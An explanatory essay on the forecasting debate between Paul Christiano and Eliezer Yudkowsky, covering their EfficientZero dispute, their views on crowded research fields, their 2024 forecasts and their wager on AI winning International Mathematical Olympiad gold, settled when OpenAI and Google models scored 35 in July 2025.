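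For Christiano, how surprising EfficientZero was depended on how much effort had already gone into learning Atari games from little data. If DeepMind had worked seriously on this problem in 2020 and failed, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Ngo suggested that DeepMind believed games and sample efficiency mattered on the way to general AI, so its neglect of the problem should count against a theory in which people work directly on what matters. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours was an uninteresting problem, and that DeepMind quite possibly thought so too. Ngo asked why DeepMind had then put so much work into Atari. Christiano said that other Atari problems were more interesting, and that Atari took up a shrinking share of DeepMind's work.

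Christiano's last objection applies to any surprising result. An event to which he gave a 10% chance can't refute his view. It favours Yudkowsky only if Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%, and then Yudkowsky has to lose credit whenever such events fail to happen. Suppose that for each of ten benchmarks Christiano gives a big jump a 10% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. If one benchmark jumps, that result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, but the nine that don't jump together favour Christiano by nearly three to one, so Christiano comes out ahead. Someone who remembered only the jump would wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky was ahead. If two benchmarks jumped, Yudkowsky would lead.

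At about the same time, DeepMind published a paper that tested similar methods on harder problems than Atari. A friend at DeepMind told the researcher Beth Barnes that the company had tried EfficientZero's main trick before it began to focus on data efficiency, found that the trick didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. On 5 November Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked whether Yudkowsky had really meant that a fourfold gain would falsify Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said he had at first expected a factor of ten to a hundred. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and that it didn't challenge Christiano's view at all.

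Three weeks later Christiano asked for credit. He argued that the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and that DeepMind had similar results and had apparently not cared much about this measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he should gain credit when two or three were. Yudkowsky agreed, telling him "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news, which tends to look less exciting later. He also expected Christiano to win a little credit most weeks and to lose a larger amount every year or two, when something did jump.

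The concession seems fair, because Christiano had guessed that MuZero wasn't aimed at this test before Barnes reported back. But neither man had given a probability for the result before seeing it, so it is unclear how much credit is due. They spent most of the exchange settling which older program to compare, what to measure and how much effort DeepMind had made. If they had agreed in October on a record to beat, a factor of improvement in frames and a probability each, they would have settled those questions before anyone knew whom the answers would help.

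Yudkowsky still saw some value in arguing about the past, since past cases are concrete and people can check the details. In the case of Go, checking moved Christiano's estimate from five years to ten. But a case that a theory's author already knows is a weak test of the theory, because a clever author can usually make it fit.

### Why Christiano expects a crowded field

Christiano gave EfficientZero little weight because hardly anyone had worked on the problem and nobody would make money from solving it. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on the last step before world-changing AI coming from mainstream research rather than a neglected area like this one. Christiano said something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption".

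He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: Atari with few frames, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these, and at least a thousand times less neglected than Atari with few frames. The winning method needn't already be the most profitable one, and it could arrive dramatically, but he expected investors to have put a lot of money into it by then because of its potential.

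He said clever insights in uncrowded fields producing big AI applications would count against his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were working on that. He said such a case could falsify his view if it happened near transformative AI, and that even somewhat earlier a single example would seriously challenge it. He added that they would first have to put numbers on "big" and "crowded", which they didn't do.

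He based this expectation on the history of technology. In September, Christiano and colleagues had discussed computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels, all of which he thought had become important gradually. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a counterexample. Christiano replied that it had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that it became an industry along the way. He accepted nuclear weapons as the most extreme case, but the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

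Yudkowsky's best argument against the crowded-field claim was an analogy with cheetahs. A thousand years ago, humans were still not the fastest animals on Earth. Someone investing in speed throughout human evolution would have put their money into better cheetahs, because human intelligence didn't produce anything faster until very late. He argued that investors might similarly fund specialised robots and overlook the research that leads to general AI, because its early versions make poor robots. Christiano answered that general AI wouldn't have to be a good robot to attract money. A mediocre version could help people design robots and, above all, better AI, and he expected this to be enormously valuable years before the end. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to replace the designers sounded to him like the world was about to end or already had. They were again disagreeing about how long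 AI would spend as a useful but limited researcher.

A reader of the transcript also objected that any surprise can be excused by defining the field narrowly enough. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field in 1903, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was more crowded. Christiano replied that the objection applies equally to rockets or solar panels, and that most progress in well-funded fields is still gradual. That is a good defence of his claim as a statement about averages, but it gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular breakthrough would count against him.

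As Christiano expected, language models have since become a very crowded field, well before transforming the economy. It is still unclear whether the decisive step will come from that field.

### What they wrote down for 2024

Yudkowsky also complained that if EfficientZero didn't count because Atari made no money, then smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in Christiano's favor either. Christiano said he would rather make predictions in advance than argue about past results this way, and offered to give a median for any question about 2024. The two then made a few forecasts that readers can now check.

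Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was real-time written translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech would probably work too, with more delay and at higher cost. He expected the method to be a dull one, training a big language model and then refining it on translated text, and guessed that Google would have a fairly large lead. His forecasts of the quality and method look about right, since general chatbots translated common languages well by the end of 2024. His guess about Google looks worse, because its rivals' chatbots could do this too.

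Christiano gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed an attentive driver, and Waymo was carrying passengers in only a few cities. Christiano had considered both outcomes more likely than not. But Yudkowsky had given no probabilities for these questions, so they can't be used to compare the two men's accuracy.

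## How the Olympiad wager was agreed

In November 2021, while MIRI was publishing the transcripts, Yudkowsky and Christiano continued their argument in the comments and finally gave probabilities for the same event. The exchange began with a jibe from Yudkowsky about the sort of person who had been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Christiano took this to include him. They then disagreed about whose turn it was to predict something. Christiano said he had offered to bet on anything, so Yudkowsky should name a question. Yudkowsky said Christiano could write down his view of the next five years and take the credit if it came true.

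Christiano eventually listed some expectations. He thought developers would train powerful AI mostly by having it imitate people on short tasks, then refine it with less feedback on longer ones. He mentioned theorem-proving, the use of software to find mathematical proofs, as a contrast. Yudkowsky replied that he probably expected more from theorem-proving than Christiano did, at least in the form of amazing demonstrations that make no money, and asked what it wouldn't be able to do within five years.

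Christiano said he would draw roughly straight lines through published results, such as those for GPT-f, a language model OpenAI had trained to write formal proofs. He guessed that in five years software would solve about 10% of the shortlist from which organisers choose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which he considered easy to automate. He thought the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away".

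### The Grand Challenge and the first numbers

The IMO Grand Challenge is a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Leonardo de Moura announced it in September 2019 in the Lean community's *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019) thread. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, one of the challenge's founders, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that he saw IMO problems as the hardest class of problems that smart people can learn to solve fairly reliably.

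Under the IMO Grand Challenge's proposed rules, the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. Like the human contestants, it has four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It may use any amount of computing power but not the internet, and it gets no partial credit. Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest. The project was still at an early stage when the wager arose. In May 2021 Selsam told the Lean community (2021) that they were a long way from being able even to state geometry problems.

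Yudkowsky thought progress in theorem-proving might depend on a new trick, not just more investment, as progress in Go had depended on combining neural networks with tree search. He "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines in 2023 and a win at the IMO in 2024. Christiano said a win in 2024 would surprise him at about the 1% level, or maybe more. He asked for Yudkowsky's probability and said that if it was only 2%, they should look for a less extreme event.

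Meanwhile a reader pointed out that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039, and thought this would make a great bet. Yudkowsky answered, "Ha! Okay then," and put his own probability at "at least 16%". He said he would have to look into the subject before he could say how much higher to go.

Yudkowsky originally gave the 16% in reply to Metaculus. He explained that he was making no claim about whether Christiano was below 16%, and that doubling a public forecast he found absurd was a little progress even if Christiano agreed with him. Christiano's estimate was far lower. The gap made Yudkowsky nervous and moved him somewhat towards Christiano, but he thought they should compare the estimates they had made before hearing each other's. He now had one early sign of the "Eliezerverse" to set against rapid economic growth as a sign of the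 "Paulverse", and he called this a "pretty bare portfolio".

Christiano raised his figure to perhaps 2% for the next three years and gave "<4%" for the end of 2025. He also worked out what eight such questions could show if he gave each event 4% and Yudkowsky gave it 12%. If none of the events happened, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of about two, or (0.96 / 0.88)^8. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5. They had only one question, so most of the possible results would favour neither of them by much.

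Yudkowsky also asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. A sceptic can say every year that some feat is more than four years away, and be right every year until shortly before it happens. Yudkowsky doubted that people can usually rule things out more than two years ahead. He recalled asking a gathering of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky said AI reached the stated level in the third year.

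Christiano replied that he had no fixed horizon, because it depended on how long and solid the trend was. Theorem-proving had attracted little money and had no good benchmarks to extrapolate. He expected to lose confidence if results got closer to the challenge, and to gain it if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion without results getting fairly close. He was trying to ignore what he knew about the laboratories' plans, but admitted that nobody had a particular reason to trust him on this.

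### Gold cutoffs and ten past contests

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. The organisers give gold to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the score needed for gold varies from year to year. Human contestants collect partial credit on problems they don't finish, but an AI without partial credit can score only in multiples of seven. Four solutions earn it 28 points, so if the cutoff is 29, it must solve a fifth problem. Four solutions can fall short even with partial credit. ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that its prover fully solved four problems at the 2025 contest and took two points on another, for a total of 30, which was enough only for silver.

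Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008 and at first relied on memory, recalling that bronze usually took three problems and gold five. At Cotra's suggestion he clarified that his 4% was for gold, since bronze would impress him much less. He guessed that simple automation could already solve 5–10% of problems, and that modest progress and a fairly serious effort could bring this to 20–40%.

He then looked through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated theorem prover would do on each.

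| Contest | Problems the AI could miss and still win gold | Christiano's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 | possible |
| 2012 | 2 | tough but possible |
| 2013 | 1 | probably not possible |
| 2014 | 1 | probably not possible |
| 2015 | 2 | possible |
| 2016 | 1 | probably not possible |
| 2017 | 2 | tough but possible |
| 2018 | 1 | tough but possible |
| 2019 | 1 | tough but possible |
| 2020 | 1 | unlikely |

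That made gold unlikely in four contests, tough but possible in four and possible in two. This was much easier than he had expected, mainly because he had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold. He never considered gold unlikely in the four years when the AI could miss two problems. In 2015, for example, he thought Problem 6 was probably too hard and gave even odds that Problem 3 was simple for a machine, but an AI could skip both and still win gold. In 2013, he thought Problem 2 looked very hard and Problem 6 looked hard, and an AI could miss only one problem.

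He still thought gold would take a surprisingly good system and some luck with the exam, but developers would have several attempts under the wager. If DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously, he expected an honourable mention and quite possibly a bronze, and the publicity might then motivate a larger effort. "Overall I'm feeling bad about my 4%," he wrote, adding that he deserved to lose some points whatever he decided. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder task of solving the exam's most difficult problem.

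Christiano made this change within a week and without any news about AI. He explained it in 2025 on the page of Manifold's prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said that people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which he and Christiano disagreed most. He also thought he had given a lower final figure because he wanted to stay consistent.

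The review also made the question less informative. Yudkowsky's 16% is four times Christiano's first figure for the end of 2025 but only twice his last one, so a gold medal would now give Yudkowsky one bit of credit instead of two. It was fair for Christiano to revise his figure before anyone could know the result. But he had attributed his first answer to his general sense of what is surprising in AI, which he had also used to judge AlphaGo and GPT-3 not very surprising, and he seems to have corrected that answer by a factor of two after only an afternoon with old exam papers.

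### The terms of February 2022

In early February 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (Some) Formal Math Problems* described a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two adapted from the IMO. The company wrote that the prover was "still very far from best-student performance", but hoped the work would help towards the Grand Challenge. The announcement prompted Christiano to state the wager publicly in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

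The wager was on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. A single success would settle the question in Yudkowsky's favour. Silver and bronze wouldn't count for either man unless Yudkowsky wanted to make separate predictions about them. Christiano considered those much more likely, at perhaps 20% for one or the other, though he said he had hardly thought about it.

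Neither man staked any money. They bet only for credit as forecasters, and Christiano also set out how a loss would change his views on AI. A gold would favour Yudkowsky by 0.16 / 0.08, a factor of two, or one bit. Four contests without a gold would favour Christiano by 0.92 / 0.84, a factor of about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit.

Both men had given only bounds, "less than 8%" and "more than 16%", which made scoring a problem because the winner could say afterwards that his true probability was more extreme. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two if an AI won gold, and asked him to name a higher figure in advance if he did. At 50%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained a factor of more than six if an AI won gold, but Christiano would have gained a factor of 1.84 if none did. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano announced that he was treating Yudkowsky's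 prediction as exactly 16%.

Astral Codex Ten said the two had finally found an empirical question they disagreed on, and advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if an AI won. The blog gave the deadline as "before 2025", which excluded the last of the four contests covered by the bet.

### Which problem is the hardest?

Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, and the last one each day is usually the hardest, so the choice was between Problem 3 and Problem 6. Under his rule, Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). He would rather have chosen after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

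This prediction was closer to his actual belief that the hardest problems, especially the ad hoc ones that fit no standard method, were very hard for machines. Winning gold was a noisier test of that belief. People who can solve the hardest problems tend to be the ones who win gold, but a machine might win by solving the routine problems in an easy year.

One commenter objected that the organisers choose problems that are hard for people, which may not be hard for computers. In 2005, Problem 3 was an inequality that software could prove in one line by writing an expression as a sum of squares. If Problem 6 had been geometry that year, the inequality would have counted as the "hardest" problem under the rule. The commenter therefore thought solving the "hardest" problem was more likely than winning gold.

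Christiano agreed that this might well be right. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality in the hardest position at perhaps 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests, and thought a serious effort would solve it half the time. That gives 5% for this kind of problem alone, more than the 4% he had stated for all kinds. He said he might want to reword the claim before anyone bet on it, and that otherwise it would be fair to mark him down if an AI succeeded through this loophole. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's forecast for it did not become part of the wager.

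Another commenter, who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest in Romania, thought gold was by far the easier target. A program that solved geometry problems by brute-force algebra could often score 14 points on the paper's two geometry problems. An easy combinatorics problem would bring it to 21, and one more in algebra or number theory would bring it to 28, enough for gold in some years. The commenter gave 2015 as an example. The five easiest problems that year were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown was a function. Specialised software might have scored 35 points on them while being far from able to solve Problem 6.

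Christiano found this plausible, although he expected most Olympiad papers to contain too many problems that an AI couldn't solve. In 2025 he estimated that solving the kinds of problem he had considered easier for machines would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. Epoch AI raised a similar concern before the 2025 contest, in an essay that a reader quoted in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. It warned that DeepMind's AlphaProof might win gold if the paper happened to have at most one hard combinatorics problem. Under the wager, a gold won through such luck would have counted in full, although Christiano said he would change his views somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

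### Open source and the end of 2025

After giving his 16% forecast, Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the technology existed, and he refused to predict whether a company would publish its system. Christiano didn't care about the requirement either, and didn't expect anyone to release a winning model, so they dropped the requirement.

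If the two men had adopted the Grand Challenge's rules unchanged, Christiano would have had a good case that he had won. When AI companies announced gold-level scores in July 2025, a member of the Lean community (2025) said he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's conditions, especially the open-source one. The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open that August.

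The condition also makes it less clear that Yudkowsky doubled the Metaculus forecast. The Metaculus question was about an open-source AI, while he was predicting any capable AI, which is more likely. One reader thought most of the forecasters had overlooked the condition and would have given later dates if reminded of it. If that reader was right, the forecasters' 8% was in effect a forecast for any capable AI, and Yudkowsky did double it. If the forecasters did take the condition into account, they would have given any capable AI more than 8%, and the gap would have been smaller.

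Yudkowsky's replacement wording differed more from the final terms. He stood by a probability of more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which an AI might show by solving past IMO problems that it hadn't trained on. Christiano's final terms required an AI built before the contest it was attempting. Under Yudkowsky's wording, a system finished in November 2025 could count, and so could one that solved the 2024 paper a year late. Christiano had said in 2021 that he wasn't very worried about whether they could tell if an AI had simply learned the answers. Yudkowsky didn't object to the stricter version in 2022.

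By early 2025 this had become a practical question for people trading on the wager on Manifold. The market's rules required only that Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledge a success. Traders argued about whether it would count if a new OpenAI model solved the 2024 paper. One said it wouldn't, because the terms required an AI built before the contest, while another wanted to ask the two men to declare the bet settled. One trader feared that one of them would admit losing the bet as written but claim to be right in spirit.

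Christiano then published detailed rules for how he would judge the 2025 contest. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had obviously not meant to let an AI attempt any past contest at any time, and that he would have given that a much higher probability. He would have accepted attempts at the 2025 paper until the end of the year, although he found that version messier and thought he would have raised his probability to 10% for it. He said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, it would mean they hadn't been predicting the same event.

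### A bold forecast at 16%

Yudkowsky had complained for months that people like Christiano get surprised by reality, but on the one question they found to bet on, he also thought the surprising event probably wouldn't happen. A reader suggested lowering the bar from gold to some rank that Yudkowsky considered more likely than not and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky answered that it would be "hella difficult" to find any event within five years to which he gave a 75% chance and Christiano 25%, and that he wanted to "get up to a nice crawl first". Another reader thought the suggestion misread Yudkowsky, arguing that he spreads his probability widely, so giving a 16% chance to a huge leap in theorem-proving doesn't commit him to expecting a smaller one.

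Christiano was uneasy about this in February because he was the one making the strong claim and had far more to lose than to gain. He would have loved Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian view, with his own probability closer to even. A commenter who took Yudkowsky's side thought most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%, but Christiano guessed most academics in AI would side with him. Early traders on Manifold were more optimistic than either man, and one reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%.

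Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take the same kind of risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky stressed that he had already named several signs that would favour Christiano's view, such as $10 million salaries for average programmers and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano replied that he never expected many programmers to earn that much, and that he didn't expect the training run until after people had faced the dangers of misaligned AI.

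## Olympiad gold in July 2025 and the settlement of the wager

No AI company claimed a medal at the 2022 or 2023 Olympiads. The first close attempt came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind ran two programs on that year's problems. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, with full marks on four problems and none on the other two. The cutoff for gold was 29, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

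A human contestant with the same score would have needed only one more point for gold, but the wager gave no partial credit, so DeepMind's programs were a whole problem short. The attempt would not have qualified anyway, because the programs ran far over the contest's time limit. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so people first had to translate the problems by hand. It searches for a proof or disproof of each statement and learns from every proof that Lean accepts. It trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest. During the contest, it trained on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself, until it found a full solution. The other program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled only geometry and solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated statement. DeepMind said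 it could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, which supports a commenter's 2022 warning to Christiano that geometry might be easy for machines.

Together the programs solved two problems in algebra, one in number theory and one in geometry, but neither of the two in combinatorics. Christiano later wrote on Manifold that this matched his expectations pretty well. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics, and more likely that an AI could solve geometry problems, some kinds of equations and the easier Problems 1 and 4. His main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover, like GPT-f, would win gold in a year when 28 points were enough. In 2024 the cutoff was 29, and the prover was far too slow.

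### Christiano's rules for the last contest

Before the 2025 contest began, Christiano posted his rules for judging it on Manifold, and *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) pointed readers to them. He would concede if someone credibly and publicly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025, the first day of the exam, had fully solved enough of that year's problems to win gold.

The AI could write its proofs in any formal language, or in ordinary prose to the standard expected of contestants. It could draft many proofs for a problem but had to choose one for marking. The company could translate the problems into a formal language if the translation stayed close to the original and gave no real help to a human contestant. If a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself.

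Christiano was strict about the AI's limit of four and a half hours for each day's three problems, and he explained how he would treat incomplete reports of its running time. If a system solved one problem almost at once and another in three hours, and its makers didn't say how long it had spent failing to solve the third, he would assume that it had divided its time equally between the two harder problems. That would leave two and a quarter hours for each, so the three-hour solution wouldn't count. If a company gave no running times, he would ask for them. If he got no answer and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that the system had exceeded the limit.

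He also explained that "built before" meant the company had already written the software and chosen the version and settings, and the computers physically existed. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, though it could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picked the winner. A hundred different companies could each make an attempt, and one success would settle the wager. He would give the benefit of the doubt to an attempt made less than a week after the contest if there was no clear sign that the company had adjusted its system after a failure.

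He was more lenient about grading. He expected companies to grade their own proofs and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible, without arguing over whether a solution deserved six points or seven. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle the market at his own probability that the answers would have won gold, assuming an effective team leader argued the AI's case to the jury.

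In the same post, written while the wager was still open, Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. A copy of the market from 12 July, three days before the exam, shows it at 45%. It had been around 85% earlier and fell as the year went on, according to a reader in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. One trader on Manifold wrote that OpenAI's o3 model "completely sucks at olympiads" and thought AlphaProof was more likely to win.

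### Two scores of 35

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced early on Saturday 19 July that one of the company's experimental language models had solved Problems 1 to 5, for 35 points out of 42. The model had worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded each proof independently and then agreed on every score.

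On Monday, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Gemini model from Google had solved the same five problems, also within the time limit and in ordinary language. The Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its proofs by the criteria they used for the students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise.

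Both companies scored 35, the cutoff for gold. The rule against partial credit made no difference, since a contestant with five perfect solutions and nothing else gets the same score. Five human contestants scored full marks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

The two systems were unlike the theorem provers that Christiano had worried about. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the company's model was a general reasoning model, not one made for the Olympiad. It thought for hours, while an earlier OpenAI reasoning model had thought for seconds. Brown also said that the result surprised many researchers inside OpenAI. He later added that the company had collected high-quality mathematical data and trained the model on it.

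Google prepared its model more specifically for the contest. The model used a mode called Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once before giving an answer. Google trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, and gave it a selection of good solutions to other mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. But it was still a language model that read the questions as the students did. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into Lean for Google's programs.

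Wei reported that his own forecast had been wrong. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei guessed that models would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems much easier than the Olympiad's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The 2025 exam also suited AI models. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was unusually easy. A reader of the OpenAI announcement pointed out that an older public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved it some of the time. But an easy exam helps human contestants too, which probably helps explain why the gold cutoff was as high as 35. A system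 that failed on any of the five easier problems would have missed gold, although four solutions had nearly been enough in 2024.

### What the companies asked others to take on trust

Dolinar confirmed Google's answers. But he said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the IMO could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether any person had helped, or whether the results were reproducible. Luong and Lockhart also acknowledged that the IMO had reviewed only the answers, not the system behind them.

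The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, was wary of comparing the AI systems with one another or with the contestants. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reproduces his argument. He imagines changing the rules for a team of students, who might get several days for each problem, work together, or get hints from their team leader. The leader might also rewrite the questions, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result that a company reported itself without disclosing its method in advance.

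Christiano's rules already covered most of these changes. He had excluded extra days and helpful rewriting, but allowed a system to work on many solutions in parallel and choose one, like Tao's cooperating team. He also allowed silent withdrawals, since any number of companies could fail without affecting the wager. His rules did not cover general hints or a library of solutions, both of which Google used. Tao's objection is a good reason not to rank a model alongside a particular student, but it matters less for the wager, which was about whether any AI could produce the proofs in the time allowed.

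OpenAI's grading was the weaker of the two. Brown said the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to propose a formal contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and he said nobody had approached it about a contest for those. So its proofs had no official marks, and its claimed score was exactly the gold cutoff of 35, so losing one point would have put it below gold. One reader of the announcement was willing to believe the model had performed at roughly the claimed level, but thought fairer judges might have put it slightly below the cutoff.

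OpenAI's proofs were also hard to read. Ernest Davis, who once placed sixth in the US Olympiad, compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself. But in the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, someone who had read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all earn full marks, although OpenAI's proof for Problem 4 went a long time without making progress.

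Christiano had said he would accept grading by the company itself if it was defensible, so OpenAI's result probably met his conditions. This did not need to be decided, because one successful AI was enough and Google's had succeeded under official marking.

### How the wager ended, and two markets that paid "No"

Commenters on Christiano's 2022 post disagreed about whether OpenAI's announcement met the wager's terms. One thought it didn't yet meet them but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and noted that the prediction market had jumped to 93%. Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording, which required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. A reader later reported that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming".

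This account of the concession is second-hand, but it fits the market's rules. An acknowledgement from either man was enough to settle the market, so Christiano's confirmation sufficed whether or not Yudkowsky claimed the win. The two men also never had to decide which version of the forecast they had meant, because an AI built before the July contest won gold there, which satisfied both Christiano's stricter terms and Yudkowsky's looser ones.

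On Polymarket, where traders bet real money, a contract on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 appears to have paid "No", the opposite of the wager's result. Traders were later selling "Yes" shares for about a tenth of a cent. The contract, which drew about $1 million in trades, named the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a separate competition with its own fund, as the sources that could establish a win. Both required developers to share their AI publicly, and neither OpenAI nor Google had released the model behind its score.

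A smaller Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), had a similar condition, requiring only that some people outside the laboratory could run the AI and produce the solutions. It resolved "No" on 29 July. That resolution could have been disputed, because researchers soon published a paper in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the first five problems. However, they had given it hints, such as to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2.

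### The fate of the hardest-problem forecast

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and he set a rule for whether Problem 3 or Problem 6 counted as the hardest. No company claimed to have solved the relevant problem in 2022 or 2023.

The rule made a difference in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, an algebra problem about an equation whose unknown is a function. Only five contestants solved it, and Google DeepMind called it the hardest problem in the competition. But under Christiano's rule, Problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. Problem 3 that year was a combinatorics problem about a sequence in which each term counts earlier appearances of the term before it, and AlphaProof failed to solve it.

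Christiano wrote the exception in 2021 because he expected combinatorics to be harder for machines than algebra, so it was more than a lucky technicality. AlphaProof's 2024 results fit this expectation. It solved Problem 6, a functional equation that defeated nearly all the contestants, but failed on both combinatorics problems, including the one in the easier position. One trader on Manifold thought the program had arguably got lucky with Problem 6. Even a lucky solution would have counted against Christiano if he had chosen the problem that the fewest people solved, and he would then have had to rely on the time limit, which the program very probably exceeded.

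In 2025, Problem 6 asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. This was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest under the rule. Neither company's model solved it. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Wei said it had recognised that it didn't have a correct one. If Problem 6 had been geometry, the rule would have switched to Problem 3, a number theory question that both models solved, and Christiano would have lost this forecast too.

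So the event he gave a 4% chance did not happen. He was wrong about the medal but right, at least in these contests, about the kind of problem that would hold machines back. The models of 2025 did solve Problem 1, a fairly easy combinatorics question, so by then the barrier was hard combinatorics problems rather than combinatorics as a whole.

It may not have lasted much longer. Two companies reportedly claimed full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. A full score would include the hardest problem by any definition. That contest came a year too late to affect the wager or Christiano's forecast.

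## How much credit the won wager earns

Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit by winning the wager, since he had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had. An onlooker who had found the two men equally credible and took their figures at face value should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of two thirds. If all four contests had passed without a gold, the same onlooker would have given Christiano's view a weight of only about 52%.

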